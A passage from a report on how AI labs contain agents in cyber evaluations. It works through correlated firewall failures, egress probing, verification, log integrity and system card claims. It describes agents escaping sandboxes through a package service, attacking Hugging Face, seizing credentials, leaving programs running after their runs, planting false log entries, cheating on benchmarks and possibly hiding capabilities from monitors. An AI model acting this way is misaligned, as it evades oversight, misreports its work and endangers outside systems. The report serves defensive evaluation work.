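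OpenAI also now expects staff to pause the activity that triggered a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. A pause rule of this kind would probably have stopped the run on June 27. The rule gives agents less time to use the control they have gained, but it does not make any safeguard tamperproof.

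### Layers that fail together

How much a second network layer adds depends mainly on whether it is really independent of the first.

Suppose, as an illustration, that an evaluator builds many test environments with two network layers each. A layer fails in an environment if the agents there find a way to change or disable it. Let q be the chance that a particular layer fails, and let q be 1 in 100. If the layers fail independently, the chance that both fail is

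P = q² = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a cause that disables both layers at once, such as a stolen password that administers both. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. Let β be the share of failures with a common cause, here 0.1. Both layers fail if the common cause occurs, which has a chance of βq. They also fail if each one fails separately for its own reasons, which has a chance of ((1 − β)q)². Leaving out the tiny overlap between these events,

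P = βq + ((1 − β)q)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081

or about 1 in 925. The second layer still reduces the risk about ninefold compared with a single layer, but the evaluator who assumed independence expected a hundredfold reduction. In 200 such environments, the chance that both layers fail in at least one is about 19%. With independent layers it would be about 2%.

More than nine-tenths of the double failures in this example come from the common cause, so improving anything else has little effect:

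| Arrangement | Chance that every layer fails |
|---|---|
| One layer | 1 in 100 |
| Two independent layers | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two layers, with a tenth of failures in common | 1 in 925 |
| Three layers, with a tenth of failures common to all | 1 in 999 |
| Two layers, with a twentieth of failures in common | 1 in 1,694 |

A third layer of confinement adds almost no protection if the same password can disable all three. Halving the share of failures that are common to all the layers helps much more, and it might only require a separate administrator account.

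Layers can also fail together without sharing any component. Suppose that nine out of ten models can never break either layer, while the tenth and strongest has a 1 in 10 chance of breaking each. Averaged over all the models, each layer fails once in 100 times, just as before. But both fail together once in 1,000 times, because the only model that can break one layer can also break the other. An evaluator who estimates q for each layer from last year's models may find that both estimates are too low for a much stronger model.

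These numbers are made up to show how the calculation works. OpenAI's technical report describes its new network layers as independent but gives no failure rate for either and no estimate of how many causes of failure they share. An evaluator can still look for shared causes, which give an agent one thing to attack instead of two. The two layers might run the same software, depend on the same kernel, take their rules from the same configuration file or accept the same administrator's login.

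The most serious common cause of failure in OpenAI's network was probably the credentials that agents obtained on July 19. They covered the secrets store, the cloud system that manages identities and permissions, and the platform that builds and updates the container environment. Two firewalls from different manufacturers would add little protection if an agent could use one of those credentials to rewrite the rules on both.

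## How isolation can be shown to hold (verifiable)

OpenAI says that it had tested and validated the sandbox its agents left in July 2026. This may well be true even though the agents got out, because a test shows only that a boundary withstood what the testers tried. Anderson wanted a monitor small and simple enough to prove correct. Almost nobody can prove a whole test environment correct, so evaluators rely on weaker evidence and need to know its limits.

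### Kinds of evidence

The evidence that a constraint is enforced ranges from a sentence in a document to a mathematical proof. The table lists the kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | Somebody believes that the constraint holds | Whether anyone checked |
| Configuration file | What the evaluator meant to build | Whether the system loaded the file, and whether other routes exist |
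| Negative test | The block stopped one attempt at one time | All other attempts, and all later times |
| Independent network record | What crossed a given point, whatever the agent or harness reported | Traffic on other routes, and attempts that nobody made |
| Adversarial testing | A capable attacker failed with the time and tools it had | A better attacker, or the same one with more time |
| Formal proof | No sequence of actions breaks the rule in a model of the system | Whether the real system matches the model |

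Every method here except a proof is better at exposing a failure of isolation than at ruling one out. A configuration file that allows outside connections is good evidence that the sandbox is open, but one that forbids them is only fair evidence that it is closed. A single test connection that gets out proves that the sandbox is open, but blocked connections can't prove that it is closed, however many there are.

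The order is also only a rough guide. A one-minute test that finds a second connection with no firewall on it is worth more than a proof that the firewall is correct. A record is useful only if someone reads it. Anthropic had held transcripts with evidence of a break-in since January 2026, but did not find that case until August.

### A negative test, step by step

*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* sets out a short protocol for evaluators. They should state the objective and scope, list the tools, credentials and egress paths, and keep network records and transcripts. They should also decide in advance who can pause a run, who escalates a problem and who notifies outsiders. The evidence about isolation comes from testing the egress paths, which evaluators should do before the run.

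The evaluator starts by stating the rule precisely enough to test. "The sandbox has no internet access" is too vague, because it leaves unclear whether a package service may fetch data from the internet on the agent's behalf. A better version is "No program in the sandbox can exchange data with any machine except the target range and the package service, either directly or through another service." The evaluator then writes down at least one forbidden attempt for each channel on the list.

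The evaluator sets up a server on the public internet, here called the receiver, as the destination for the connection attempts, so that any that get out do not reach a stranger's server. Before the test, the evaluator should check that an ordinary computer can connect to the receiver and that the sandbox can connect to something it is allowed to reach. Without these two checks, a receiver that is down or a broken test program would look the same as a working firewall.

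A script inside the sandbox then makes the forbidden attempts, with the same account, tools and permissions the agent will have. A script is better than a model here because a model might decline to try. Each attempt carries its own random code, so the evaluator can match anything that reaches the receiver to the attempt that sent it. To test the package service, the script can request a package that exists only on the receiver.

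The result has to come from outside the sandbox. An error message on the inside shows that the script got no answer, but data may still have left. The evaluator therefore compares the log of the network gate with the log of the receiver. For a direct connection, there are four possible results:

| Gate's log | Receiver's log | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt dropped | Nothing arrived | The block worked for this attempt |
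| No attempt | Nothing arrived | Inconclusive, since the attempt may never have reached the gate |
| No attempt | Code arrived | A route avoids the gate, so the check is not always invoked |
| Attempt allowed | Code arrived | The gate applied the wrong rule |

The second row is not a pass, though it is easy to mistake for one. Li and colleagues took care to avoid this mistake in their audit of coding agents.

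If any code arrives, the run does not start. If none arrives, the evaluator saves both logs with the exact configuration and software versions, because the result applies only to that setup. The script runs again after every change to the sandbox image, network rules, harness, credentials or shared services, and after anyone enables a new tool. It takes seconds, so it can also run each time a sandbox starts.

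This would have caught the open connection at Irregular. It would probably not have caught the weakness at OpenAI, where the outbound controls blocked direct connections but agents got out through Artifactory, the package service. Even a test request sent through Artifactory might have failed to get out. According to OpenAI's timeline, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service returned errors on July 6, about twelve hours after it came online, and an agent succeeded about 35 hours later.

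### An independent verifier

An evaluator who relies on the firewall's own log to confirm that it dropped a connection is trusting the component under test. A fault that lets traffic through may also corrupt the log. Lu's November 2026 article proposes an "independent verifier", separate from the firewall, that uses test evidence to determine whether the firewall enforced the restriction.

In Lu's example, the restriction is that the sandbox cannot connect to the public internet. Someone attempts a test connection, and the verifier examines a network trace collected by a separate system to determine whether the firewall blocked that connection. Neither the agents nor the firewall may alter the evidence or the criteria for judging it. The evidence store keeps the configuration, the trace and the verdict so that a person can review them. If the environment later changes in a way that could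 affect the firewall, the verifier checks again.

Lu applies the ban on interference both to the agents being evaluated and to those that help run the evaluation, for example by preparing tasks or reviewing results. A helper's role is no reason to trust it, since it may run on the same kind of model as the agents being evaluated.

The article proposes a design but does not report a trial of it. The verifier makes a pass more credible, but it has the same limits as the negative test because it covers only one restriction and the connections someone chose to attempt.

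### What 300 clean probes show

An evaluator may hope to get from single tests to a general claim by running many of them. Suppose that each probe has the same chance p of getting out, and that the probes are independent. The chance that none of n probes gets out is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring. For 300 probes:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

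p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

300 probes without a failure rule out a failure rate above about 1% at the 95% confidence level. When the number of probes, n, is large, this upper bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean probes | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

The three failed attempts on July 6 were therefore compatible with a success rate of more than one in two.

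A bound of 1% is also less reassuring than it sounds. If the true rate were 1%, agents that made 1,000 attempts would almost certainly get out. Suppose the evaluator wants the chance of any escape in N future attempts to be below 5%. The rate then has to be below about 0.0513/N, and supporting that bound takes

n ≈ 2.996 ÷ (0.0513/N) ≈ 58N

clean probes. The evaluator has to probe about 58 times for every attempt that the agents will make. For 1,000 runs with ten attempts each, that is around 584,000 probes.

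#### What counts as a separate probe

A fixed firewall rule treats identical requests the same way, so testing 300 of them provides little more information than testing one. Repetition helps detect intermittent faults, such as a rule that sometimes loads late.

The formula also works when the evaluator draws at random from a large group. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 sandboxes, tests 300 chosen at random and finds them all closed. At the 95% confidence level, as many as 97 of the 10,000 could still be open. It would be better to test all 10,000 as they start, which a script can do easily, because this removes sampling error for the connections the script tests.

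#### An agent that searches

The bound covers only the kinds of failure the evaluator tested for, and an agent trying to escape will not limit itself to those.

If an environment has a very large number of possible routes out and one in 1,000 is open, an evaluator who probes 300 at random has a 74% chance of finding no opening (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). An agent that tries 5,000 at random has a 99.3% chance of finding one. In nearly three-quarters of such environments, the agent gets out even though the evaluator found no opening.

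Real agents do better than random choice because they read error messages, follow up partial successes and, at OpenAI, read one another's notes. The evaluator's probes may be worse than random because they come from a written list, and more probes of the listed routes will never find a route that is missing from it.

The chance of an escape also varies from run to run. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the unauthorised message board when tasks were harder and when they had more reasoning tokens (text in which to think). Tasks that no model had ever solved were 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the ExploitGym tasks discussed on the board. Seeing no escapes in 300 runs on short, solvable tasks would therefore be weak evidence that agents would not escape during long runs on unsolved ones.

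Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. Tests in which no agent escaped were better evidence of isolation when few agents looked for a way out, though they never guaranteed it.

### Attackers as testers

Adversarial testing partly makes up for this because the tester also searches for ways out. A human specialist or an AI agent gets the same access as the agent under evaluation and is told to break out. If the attacker succeeds, the evaluator has found a real gap. If the attacker fails, the test shows only that this attacker could not break out with this budget.

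The ideal attacker for testing a sandbox would be at least as capable as the model the sandbox has to contain. When that model is the strongest its developer has built, it may be the only attacker that capable, and the evaluator would then have to let it attack the sandbox before knowing whether the sandbox can contain it.

Lu's "nested containment" places the sandbox inside an independently enforced outer boundary. Between the two are the fixed controls, the monitor, the evidence store and a simulated outside system. An agent that breaks out of the sandbox reaches the simulated system, where the evaluator can watch what it does without putting a real system at risk. The run may continue after the sandbox fails, but it must stop if the agent threatens the outer boundary, if the agent reaches an agreed limit or if monitoring becomes inadequate.

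Under Lu's rules, OpenAI's staff could have let the run continue on June 27 only if an independent boundary had separated Artifactory from the internet.

In nested containment, the evaluator tests the inner boundary while assuming that the outer one holds. The evaluator needs separate evidence for the outer boundary, and should keep that boundary simple enough for the evidence to be strong. A machine with no physical connection to any outside network is easier to check than a proxy with a long list of permissions.

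Lu notes that a capable agent may also conceal what it can do if it recognises that someone is monitoring it. If the agent never seriously attacked the sandbox, a clean result shows nothing about the sandbox's strength. Lu's "silent monitoring" pattern reduces this risk by sending records out through a one-way channel and never returning the findings to the agent, so the agent can learn less about what the evaluators are looking for.

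Lu's remaining patterns cover decisions made during the run. "Diverse supervisors" are people or AI systems that assess a proposed action from different perspectives before it goes ahead, while fixed controls enforce the rules for deciding. "Coordinated shutdown" stops the agent and everything it has started, such as delegated work, scheduled tasks and programs that run on their own. Shutdown also matters for evidence, because a test can appear to be over while something the agent left behind is still active. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face incident set up programs that sent information to other agents after their own runs ended.

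### What a proof adds

A proof of isolation covers every attempt that is possible in a model of the system, whereas a test covers only the attempts that somebody made. An agent therefore gains nothing within that model by searching longer.

A program can check a simple firewall's rules for unintended openings much faster than an evaluator can probe every destination. Under the older version of the internet protocol, which is still common, an address has 32 bits and a port number, which identifies a service on a machine, has 16. That makes 2⁴⁸ combinations, or about 281 trillion. At 1,000 probes a second, an evaluator would need almost 9,000 years to try them all. But the rules describe the set of addresses and ports that the firewall permits, and a program can subtract the set that the evaluator intended to permit in moments. If nothing is left, the rules permit no destination outside the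 intended scope.

The conclusion still depends on several assumptions:

- The firewall's software carries out the rules as written.
- The firewall has loaded the same rules that the proof examined.
- All traffic from the sandbox passes through the firewall.
- No permitted destination passes requests on to a forbidden one.

A formal proof can replace some checks of isolation. The proofs for the seL4 operating system kernel, for example, show that its code follows its specification. But a proof about software cannot rule out unauthorized physical connections, such as a second network cable plugged into the machine.

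A proof of this kind might well have succeeded for the outbound controls around OpenAI's containers, which did block direct connections. But it would have relied on the false assumption that Artifactory would not relay other requests. The proof would still have been useful, because stating the assumption in writing would have allowed someone to ask what evidence supported it.

Evaluators can therefore combine the methods by formally verifying the parts of the system that are small enough, using negative tests to check that the running system matches the model used in the proof, and having attackers try to break the assumptions. The argument for isolation is no stronger than the evidence for its weakest necessary assumption.

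### Rechecking after every change

All of this evidence applies only to the time when it was collected. In its technical report, OpenAI concluded that "it is not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once" (an invariant is a property that should hold at all times), because production environments change quickly and people make mistakes. It added that several changes that look unrelated can combine over days or weeks to open a gap, and that an engineer may change a system without realising that it has anything to do with security.

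A sandbox can become weaker even when nobody changes it. On July 19, agents at OpenAI took control of a machine through a recently published flaw in its kernel. The flaw already existed, but publication made it much easier to exploit. New information about the software is therefore a reason to repeat the tests, as is a more capable model.

OpenAI proposes that organisations have their own AI agents continuously try to break the invariants. It is developing tools for this that will cover supporting services and configuration as well as individual controls, and it is adding automated probers that regularly test whether controls work. Much of this was still a plan when OpenAI described it in August, but by October its red-teaming agents had found escapes from hardened virtual machines. These findings are good evidence that the testing is serious, but they also show that the boundaries still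 had gaps.

How often an evaluator should repeat a test depends on how fast agents find gaps. If a gap appears at a random moment and the evaluator tests every T hours, the gap stays open for an average of T/2 hours before the next test, assuming the test can detect it. That average is three and a half days for weekly testing and twelve hours for daily testing. Agents reached the internet through OpenAI's rebuilt package service in less than 47 hours, so weekly testing would usually have been too slow. Testing before every run would keep new runs from starting in an environment with a known kind of gap.

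The US government now recommends such checks. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten practices for incidents in training and evaluation, including verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work. At OpenAI, agents were back on the internet within about a day of cyber evaluations resuming on July 7. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) described the agencies' document as the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing sandboxes during model tests, but noted that it is voluntary.

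Constant retesting is expensive for small organisations. Lu suggests that teams sharing an evaluation environment could reuse evidence about its controls and test only what differs in their own set-up. This would save a lot of work, but somebody has to judge which differences matter, and Lu leaves that problem to future research. Until there is a reliable method, an evaluator who borrows another team's result should at least repeat the negative tests that take little work.

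### Whether the records can be trusted

The evaluator sees most of this evidence as records, so an agent that can change those records can make a failed test look like a pass. The federal practices include validating and securing monitors, as well as collecting and retaining evidence.

One protection against later changes is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short string, and with a good one, nobody knows a practical way to find a different text that gives the same string. Let rᵢ be the i-th record, let H be the hash function, and let ‖ mean that two texts are joined. The logging system calculates

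hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Each value in the chain depends on all the records before it, so changing an old record changes every value after it. If the system sends its latest value each hour to a machine outside the agent's reach, an intruder who rewrites anything older than an hour will leave a mismatch that an auditor can find. The chain cannot reveal that a record was already false when the system received it.

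After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reported no manipulation that affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found small false entries and could not rule out larger ones.

Records can also have gaps. METR estimated that its transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board from July 7 to 13. Some transcripts ended early, and others lost material when containers reset. METR also pointed out that agents' activity can change or delete relevant data, so the gaps may not be random. An agent may have taken an action even if such a record contains no trace of it.

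OpenAI collected its copy of the message board on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that ran Artifactory. METR thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the messages, but could not exclude it. A hash value stored elsewhere before July 19 would have let the investigators check.

### The outside investigation at OpenAI

The investigation that produced these estimates shows how much outsiders can verify when a developer gives them access. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days, over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of its models.

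OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from July 7 onwards. The investigators had seven questions to answer, mostly about what the agents did and why. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could request data and speak to researchers. They also could not run the research model that powered about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators state that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the report.

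The investigators tested whether OpenAI had given them enough transcripts. After the first visit they had about 285. They took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Of 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated this with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

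OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, which it had selected with a simple search the investigators could understand. This time they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, linked another six to a likely or certain author, and could not link the last one to any author. By the same kind of calculation as for the clean probes, one failure in 100 means that agents outside the set wrote at most about 4.7% of the messages, at the 95% confidence level.

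The board and the transcripts came from different systems, so comparing them would probably have revealed an accidental omission from either one, as it did the first time. The comparison was less likely to reveal deliberate omission, because OpenAI supplied both sets, but the investigators noticed no sign of that.

The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, do most of the analysis. They found that the model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. They spot-checked its work, but its reports ran to well over a thousand pages.

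The investigation provides good evidence of roughly how many agents used the board and joined the attack, but much less about isolation. Greenblatt noted in a summary on Redwood Research's site that the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the compromise, and the planned repairs. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, and confirming its claims was not part of their task. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings.

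A longer investigation on the same terms would have produced a better history of the attack, but no evidence about whether the new sandbox maintains isolation. To test this, outsiders would need permission to attempt forbidden connections from inside the sandbox and to collect the network records themselves.

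## What system cards say about isolation, and what was in force

METR and Redwood Research could ask OpenAI for transcripts and speak to its researchers. Most people who want to know how a developer contained its agents have only the system card, which the developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. A developer can state in the card that a test ran offline, and readers usually have no way to find out whether it did, though an incident occasionally reveals this.

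OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated July 9, twelve days before the company disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated September 3. Both describe tests on ExploitGym and tests by Irregular and AISI, so they can be compared fairly closely, and the differences give some idea of what the company decided to add.

### Five grades

A statement about isolation can give a reader more or less to go on:

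| Grade | What the card provides |
|---|---|
| Not stated | No description of the limit |
| Declared | A statement that the limit existed |
| Mechanism named | What upheld the limit, such as a firewall or a software setting |
| Test reported | An attempt to cross the limit, with its result |
| Independently checked | A test or review by someone outside the organisation that ran the environment |

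The grade covers only what the document states. "Not stated" therefore does not mean that a limit was missing, since a firewall can be in force without any card mentioning it. A later incident counts against a card only if it happened in the environment the card describes. Two companies can run the same benchmark on quite different networks, so a shared benchmark name does not show that the environment was the same.

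A declaration does tell the reader something, since a developer who had opened a connection on purpose would not normally describe the test as offline. It says very little about mistakes. Suppose, as an illustration, that 2 in 100 environments meant to be offline have an open connection that nobody has noticed. Their developers will describe all 100 as offline, so a reader of any one description should still put the chance of an open connection at 2%. Now suppose that a developer also reports a negative test that catches 95% of such mistakes and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance is

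P(open | clean test) = (0.02 × 0.05) ÷ (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98) ≈ 0.001

or about 1 in 1,000. In this example the reported test cuts the risk about twentyfold, and the declaration on its own does not cut it at all.

### The card from before the disclosure

The GPT-5.6 card describes a careful method for scoring cyber tests but gives much less detail about what kept the agent contained. In one of the tests, VulnLMP, the model searches for unknown flaws in widely used software over long periods. OpenAI treated a crash only as a lead, and credited a real effect only when the proof came through channels that the verifier controlled. Lu's independent verifier applies the same principle to a firewall.

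None of the card's descriptions of its cyber tests names a mechanism of isolation or reports a test of one:

| Test and who ran it | Words in the card | Limit they concern | Incident in the same environment | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag set (OpenAI) | "access to a headless Linux box" | None | None established | Not stated |
| CVE-Bench, attacks on web applications (OpenAI) | "in a sandbox environment" | Where the agent acts | None established | Declared |
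| ExploitGym (OpenAI) | "a restricted remote target" | The machine under attack | Agents in ExploitGym runs took over the package service; link to the card's own runs not established | Declared for the target, not stated for the network |
| VulnLMP, ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro (OpenAI) | None on isolation | None | None established | Not stated |
| Three suites of hacking tasks (Irregular) | None on isolation | None | Open connection in an Irregular scenario; link to these suites not established | Not stated |
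| Capture-the-flag tasks and ranges (AISI) | None on isolation | None | A security alert in an AISI cyber test, which the card itself reports | Not stated |

ExploitGym is the most important case. According to OpenAI's technical report, by July 5 responders had linked suspicious activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the package service was compromised. The system card came out four days later, but its account of ExploitGym includes neither finding.

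This does not make anything in the card false, largely because the card claimed so little. "Restricted" describes the target, and the card never says whether the agents could reach the internet. OpenAI's July statement does not say whether the runs behind the published scores were among those affected. The scores must come from runs before July 9, so they cannot include the attack on Hugging Face itself, but agents had already controlled the package service between June 26 and July 4.

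Its wording could also mislead a reader looking for a limit. It counts a challenge as solved only if the model retrieves a flag "outside its authorized scope". The scope here is a boundary in the puzzle that the agent is supposed to cross, not a limit on which systems the evaluator permits it to touch. The September card drops the phrase and says that the model must get the flag by running code on the target.

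OpenAI's later statements about ExploitGym were more specific than the card. The July 21 statement named the package proxy as the only network access. A July 28 update said that the environment "did not provide the models with direct Internet access", which is accurate only because of the word "direct". In August, the technical report described the environment as OpenAI intended it, under a heading saying that evaluations like ExploitGym "were conducted in a secure environment", although the rest of the report describes how agents got out.

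#### A route out, mentioned under cheating

The July card contains one good clue about a network, in a section on AISI's alignment tests. In AISI's cyber tests, GPT-5.5 had tried to cheat in 15% of its attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12%. While working on a task that could not be solved, GPT-5.6 Sol ran code on an outside service with credentials that OpenAI describes as non-sensitive, which set off a security alert in AISI's infrastructure. This incident appears to be the failed attempt on that infrastructure that AISI described later in July.

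An agent needs a route to the outside to use an outside service, so a reader could infer that at least one of AISI's tests was connected to the internet, but only from a sentence about cheating. The card's section on AISI's cyber results does not mention the connection. It does warn that the ranges are simpler than real company networks, which affects what the scores mean.

#### Autonomy tests

Both cards also report tests of whether a model could speed up AI research. For one of these, PostTrainBench Lite, the cards state that the agent receives a small language model to improve, a graphics processor, five hours and internet access. They also explain that another model checks for cheating, such as training on the test questions. They do not specify which sites the agent may contact or what would stop it from contacting others, so any limit on its internet access is "not stated".

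METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much, including by exploiting bugs in the test environment, that METR did not consider its usual measurement of the model's abilities reliable. The July card's summary of METR's tests discusses how the cheating affected this measurement, but it, too, does not describe the environment's boundary.

### The card from after the disclosure

The September card says more, both about individual tests and about OpenAI's own research systems:

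| Test or system, and who ran it | Words in the card | Limit they concern | Mechanism or test given | Later evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym (OpenAI) | "keeps the environment offline throughout each run" | Internet access | A new version of the benchmark, with package installation disabled | None established | Mechanism named |
| Three suites of hacking tasks (Irregular) | "sandboxed environments without public internet access" | Internet access | None | None established | Declared |
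| Attacks on a browser and an operating system (OpenAI) | "only supervise the model for safety and validation" | What the agent does with its web access | Human experts; no account of how they could block an action | None established | Declared |
| Message-board test (OpenAI) | "cannot connect to the Internet" | Internet access | None | None established | Declared |
| Simulated supply-chain attack (AISI) | "all tool calls were simulated by other LLMs" | Contact with real systems | Simulated tools in place of real ones | None established | Mechanism named |
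| Internal sandboxes (OpenAI) | "containers, operating systems and hardened virtual machines" | Escape from the software that runs the agent's code | The layers quoted; attacks on similar first-layer software | By October, OpenAI's own red-teaming agents had escaped from hardened virtual machines | Mechanism named |
| Research network (OpenAI) | "continuous automated testing of workload and network boundaries" | Access to the internet and other internal networks | Testing mentioned, without results | By October, the same agents had found new paths to the internet | Declared |

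No statement in either table qualifies as "test reported". The last row comes closest, because the card says that the boundary is tested, but it does not give the results. The October findings do not contradict the card, which promised hardening and testing but never claimed that the boundary had no gaps. They do show that readers could not learn much about the boundary from the word "testing".

#### ExploitGym goes offline

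The clearest improvement concerns ExploitGym. The July card did not mention the benchmark's network. The September card says that a new version of the benchmark's software disables package installation during a run and keeps the environment offline. OpenAI says these changes are meant to discourage cheating and reduce the ways an agent might escape the sandbox.

This removes the kind of route agents had used, since an agent that cannot install packages during the run does not need a package service. It is a stronger change than patching the service again.

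It would be easy to argue about the grade.

The card names the software that imposes the limit, so its statement is classed here as "mechanism named". The card does not say what else would block a packet if that software were misconfigured, or whether anyone tested the limit by trying to send one. A stricter reader could class the statement as "declared".

Another change works in the opposite direction. In July OpenAI reported ExploitGym results under time limits of two and six hours, but in September it set no time limit and only capped how much text the model could generate. Agents may therefore have spent longer inside the new environment than the old one, which would have given them more chances to look for a gap.

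#### Irregular's environments

The July card did not describe Irregular's network either. The September card says that Irregular "reported" running its tests without public internet access. The wording makes the source clear, but the claim still depends on the contractor's own account.

Earlier in the year, prompts for tests in Irregular's environments incorrectly told several developers' models that they had no internet access. Nothing suggests that the statement was false again in the tests of GPT-6 Astra, and the earlier incidents do not count against this card. But Irregular had believed the earlier statement too. The result of a simple test connection would probably have helped readers more here than for any other sentence about isolation in the card.

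OpenAI had said in August that it would review what isolation it expects from outside testers. The passage on Irregular does not say whether the review was finished, or whether Irregular had to show OpenAI anything before the tests began.

#### Tests with web access

In the most demanding tests in the September card, the agent had web access. OpenAI's experts asked GPT-6 Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system, and let it start up to 64 subagents. It compromised the browser after 29 hours, but that version turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and the agent needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

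OpenAI says the targets were in a lab setting and experts supervised the model for safety. "Web access" could mean a search tool that returns pages or a connection that carries any traffic the agent sends. The agent ran in the standard harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Codex has an Auto-review feature, in which a second model can block certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. In describing these tests, OpenAI does not say whether Auto-review was on.

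Still, readers know that a connection existed and can ask what limited it. The July card gave no such information about VulnLMP, the nearest equivalent.

#### Attacks on the parts of a sandbox

A new test, Sandbox Bench, provides the card's most useful evidence about enforcement, although OpenAI presents it as a measure of the model's skill. Its 22 challenges are based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses inside its own systems, including runtimes that execute an agent's code, parsers that read files, and egress proxies that pass traffic out of a sandbox. The model gets the source code and has to find and exploit a flaw.

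| Type of software | Broken by GPT-6 Astra | Broken by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Runtimes | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| File parsers | 5 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Egress proxies | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

Only one of the flaws was previously known. OpenAI says that further layers contain these components, so its security does not depend on them, and that the test shows where to strengthen the first layer.

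The results do not show that an agent could leave OpenAI's sandbox. The software was only "inspired by" internal systems, and the test did not include the outer layers. Three proxies are also far too few for a reliable rate, since one success in three is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 91%. But the difference between the two models is large, so a boundary that an evaluator had tested against GPT-5.6 Sol in July would have needed testing again in September, even if its code had not changed.

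#### Tools that do nothing

For its part of the September card, AISI used a different kind of isolation to test whether GPT-6 Astra would attack outside software projects, as agents had done in AISI's range test that July. Instead of running the agent's commands, AISI had other language models read each tool call and write a plausible reply, so the agent could "publish" malicious code without any code leaving the test.

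Simulated tools are easier to assess than a firewall because there is no network connection behind them. The evaluator still has to make sure that no real tool remains available, and the models that write the tools' replies have to run somewhere. The card states that AISI used an internal version of the Inspect Petri software and that no real systems were reachable.

The test also measured how well a declared limit works. When the stated scope did not mention internet access, the agent attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 samples (12%). When the scope ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%), a thirtyfold reduction. If the lower rate held in real runs, an evaluator who relied on the wording alone would still have about a 98% chance of at least one such attack in 1,000 runs. The rate may differ in real runs, because the agent often suspected that the test environment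 was simulated.

### More about conduct than containment

Most of what OpenAI added after the Hugging Face incident concerns how the model behaves. In one new test, researchers took very difficult ExploitGym problems and planted a second flag in a nearby service that the agent had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, mounted a substantial attack on such services in 55.4% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

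That is valuable to know, and OpenAI revised the card on September 9 to stress that finding no failures in a test does not establish that a model will be reliable elsewhere. But the test measures whether an agent tries to cross a line. To judge what would have happened if it had tried, a reader has only a few sentences about networks and virtual machines. The strength of the boundary matters less if a model never attacks it, but developers build boundaries because nobody can be sure that a model never will.

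The September card also has a section on how OpenAI uses the model internally, which the July card's table of contents does not list. According to that section, the company introduced strict controls for training and evaluations after the incident and paused work that did not comply with its new safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, lists a similar section in its contents, so this part of the change lasted for at least one more release.

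OpenAI might have written much of the new section even without the incident. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in its risk framework, and the framework requires safeguards for internal use of such a model. The change to ExploitGym is easier to connect to the incident, since it removed package installation and OpenAI gave sandbox escape as one of the reasons.

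OpenAI's other announcements from this period also mostly declare limits. Before releasing the model, OpenAI listed the stricter controls it was adding, including "isolated testing environments, restricted network and tool access". In another account, OpenAI says it paused some frontier training for two weeks to harden its infrastructure, including isolation and network controls, and held back certain larger training runs for longer. It restarted one large run on August 28 under new safety and security requirements. A pause like this is expensive, so it is good evidence that the company took the problem seriously, though it is weaker evidence that the new controls worked.

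The new description of ExploitGym takes two sentences, so a developer can add a clear statement about a test's network without much trouble. Two cards from one developer are too few to establish whether reporting improved across the industry.

### Checking a card after publication

In July, Anthropic said it had carefully audited two public benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench, "for signs of harm" after including them in its system card for Claude Mythos 5. It could do this because it generally keeps transcripts of benchmark runs. Anthropic added that in most of its cyber evaluations, the environment is not connected to the internet and the model is told so.

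An audit of this kind can find an agent that did damage, but it is less able to show that the network was closed, because an agent that solves its task in the ordinary way may never try to connect. Readers also can't tell from the word "most" which evaluations were the exceptions.

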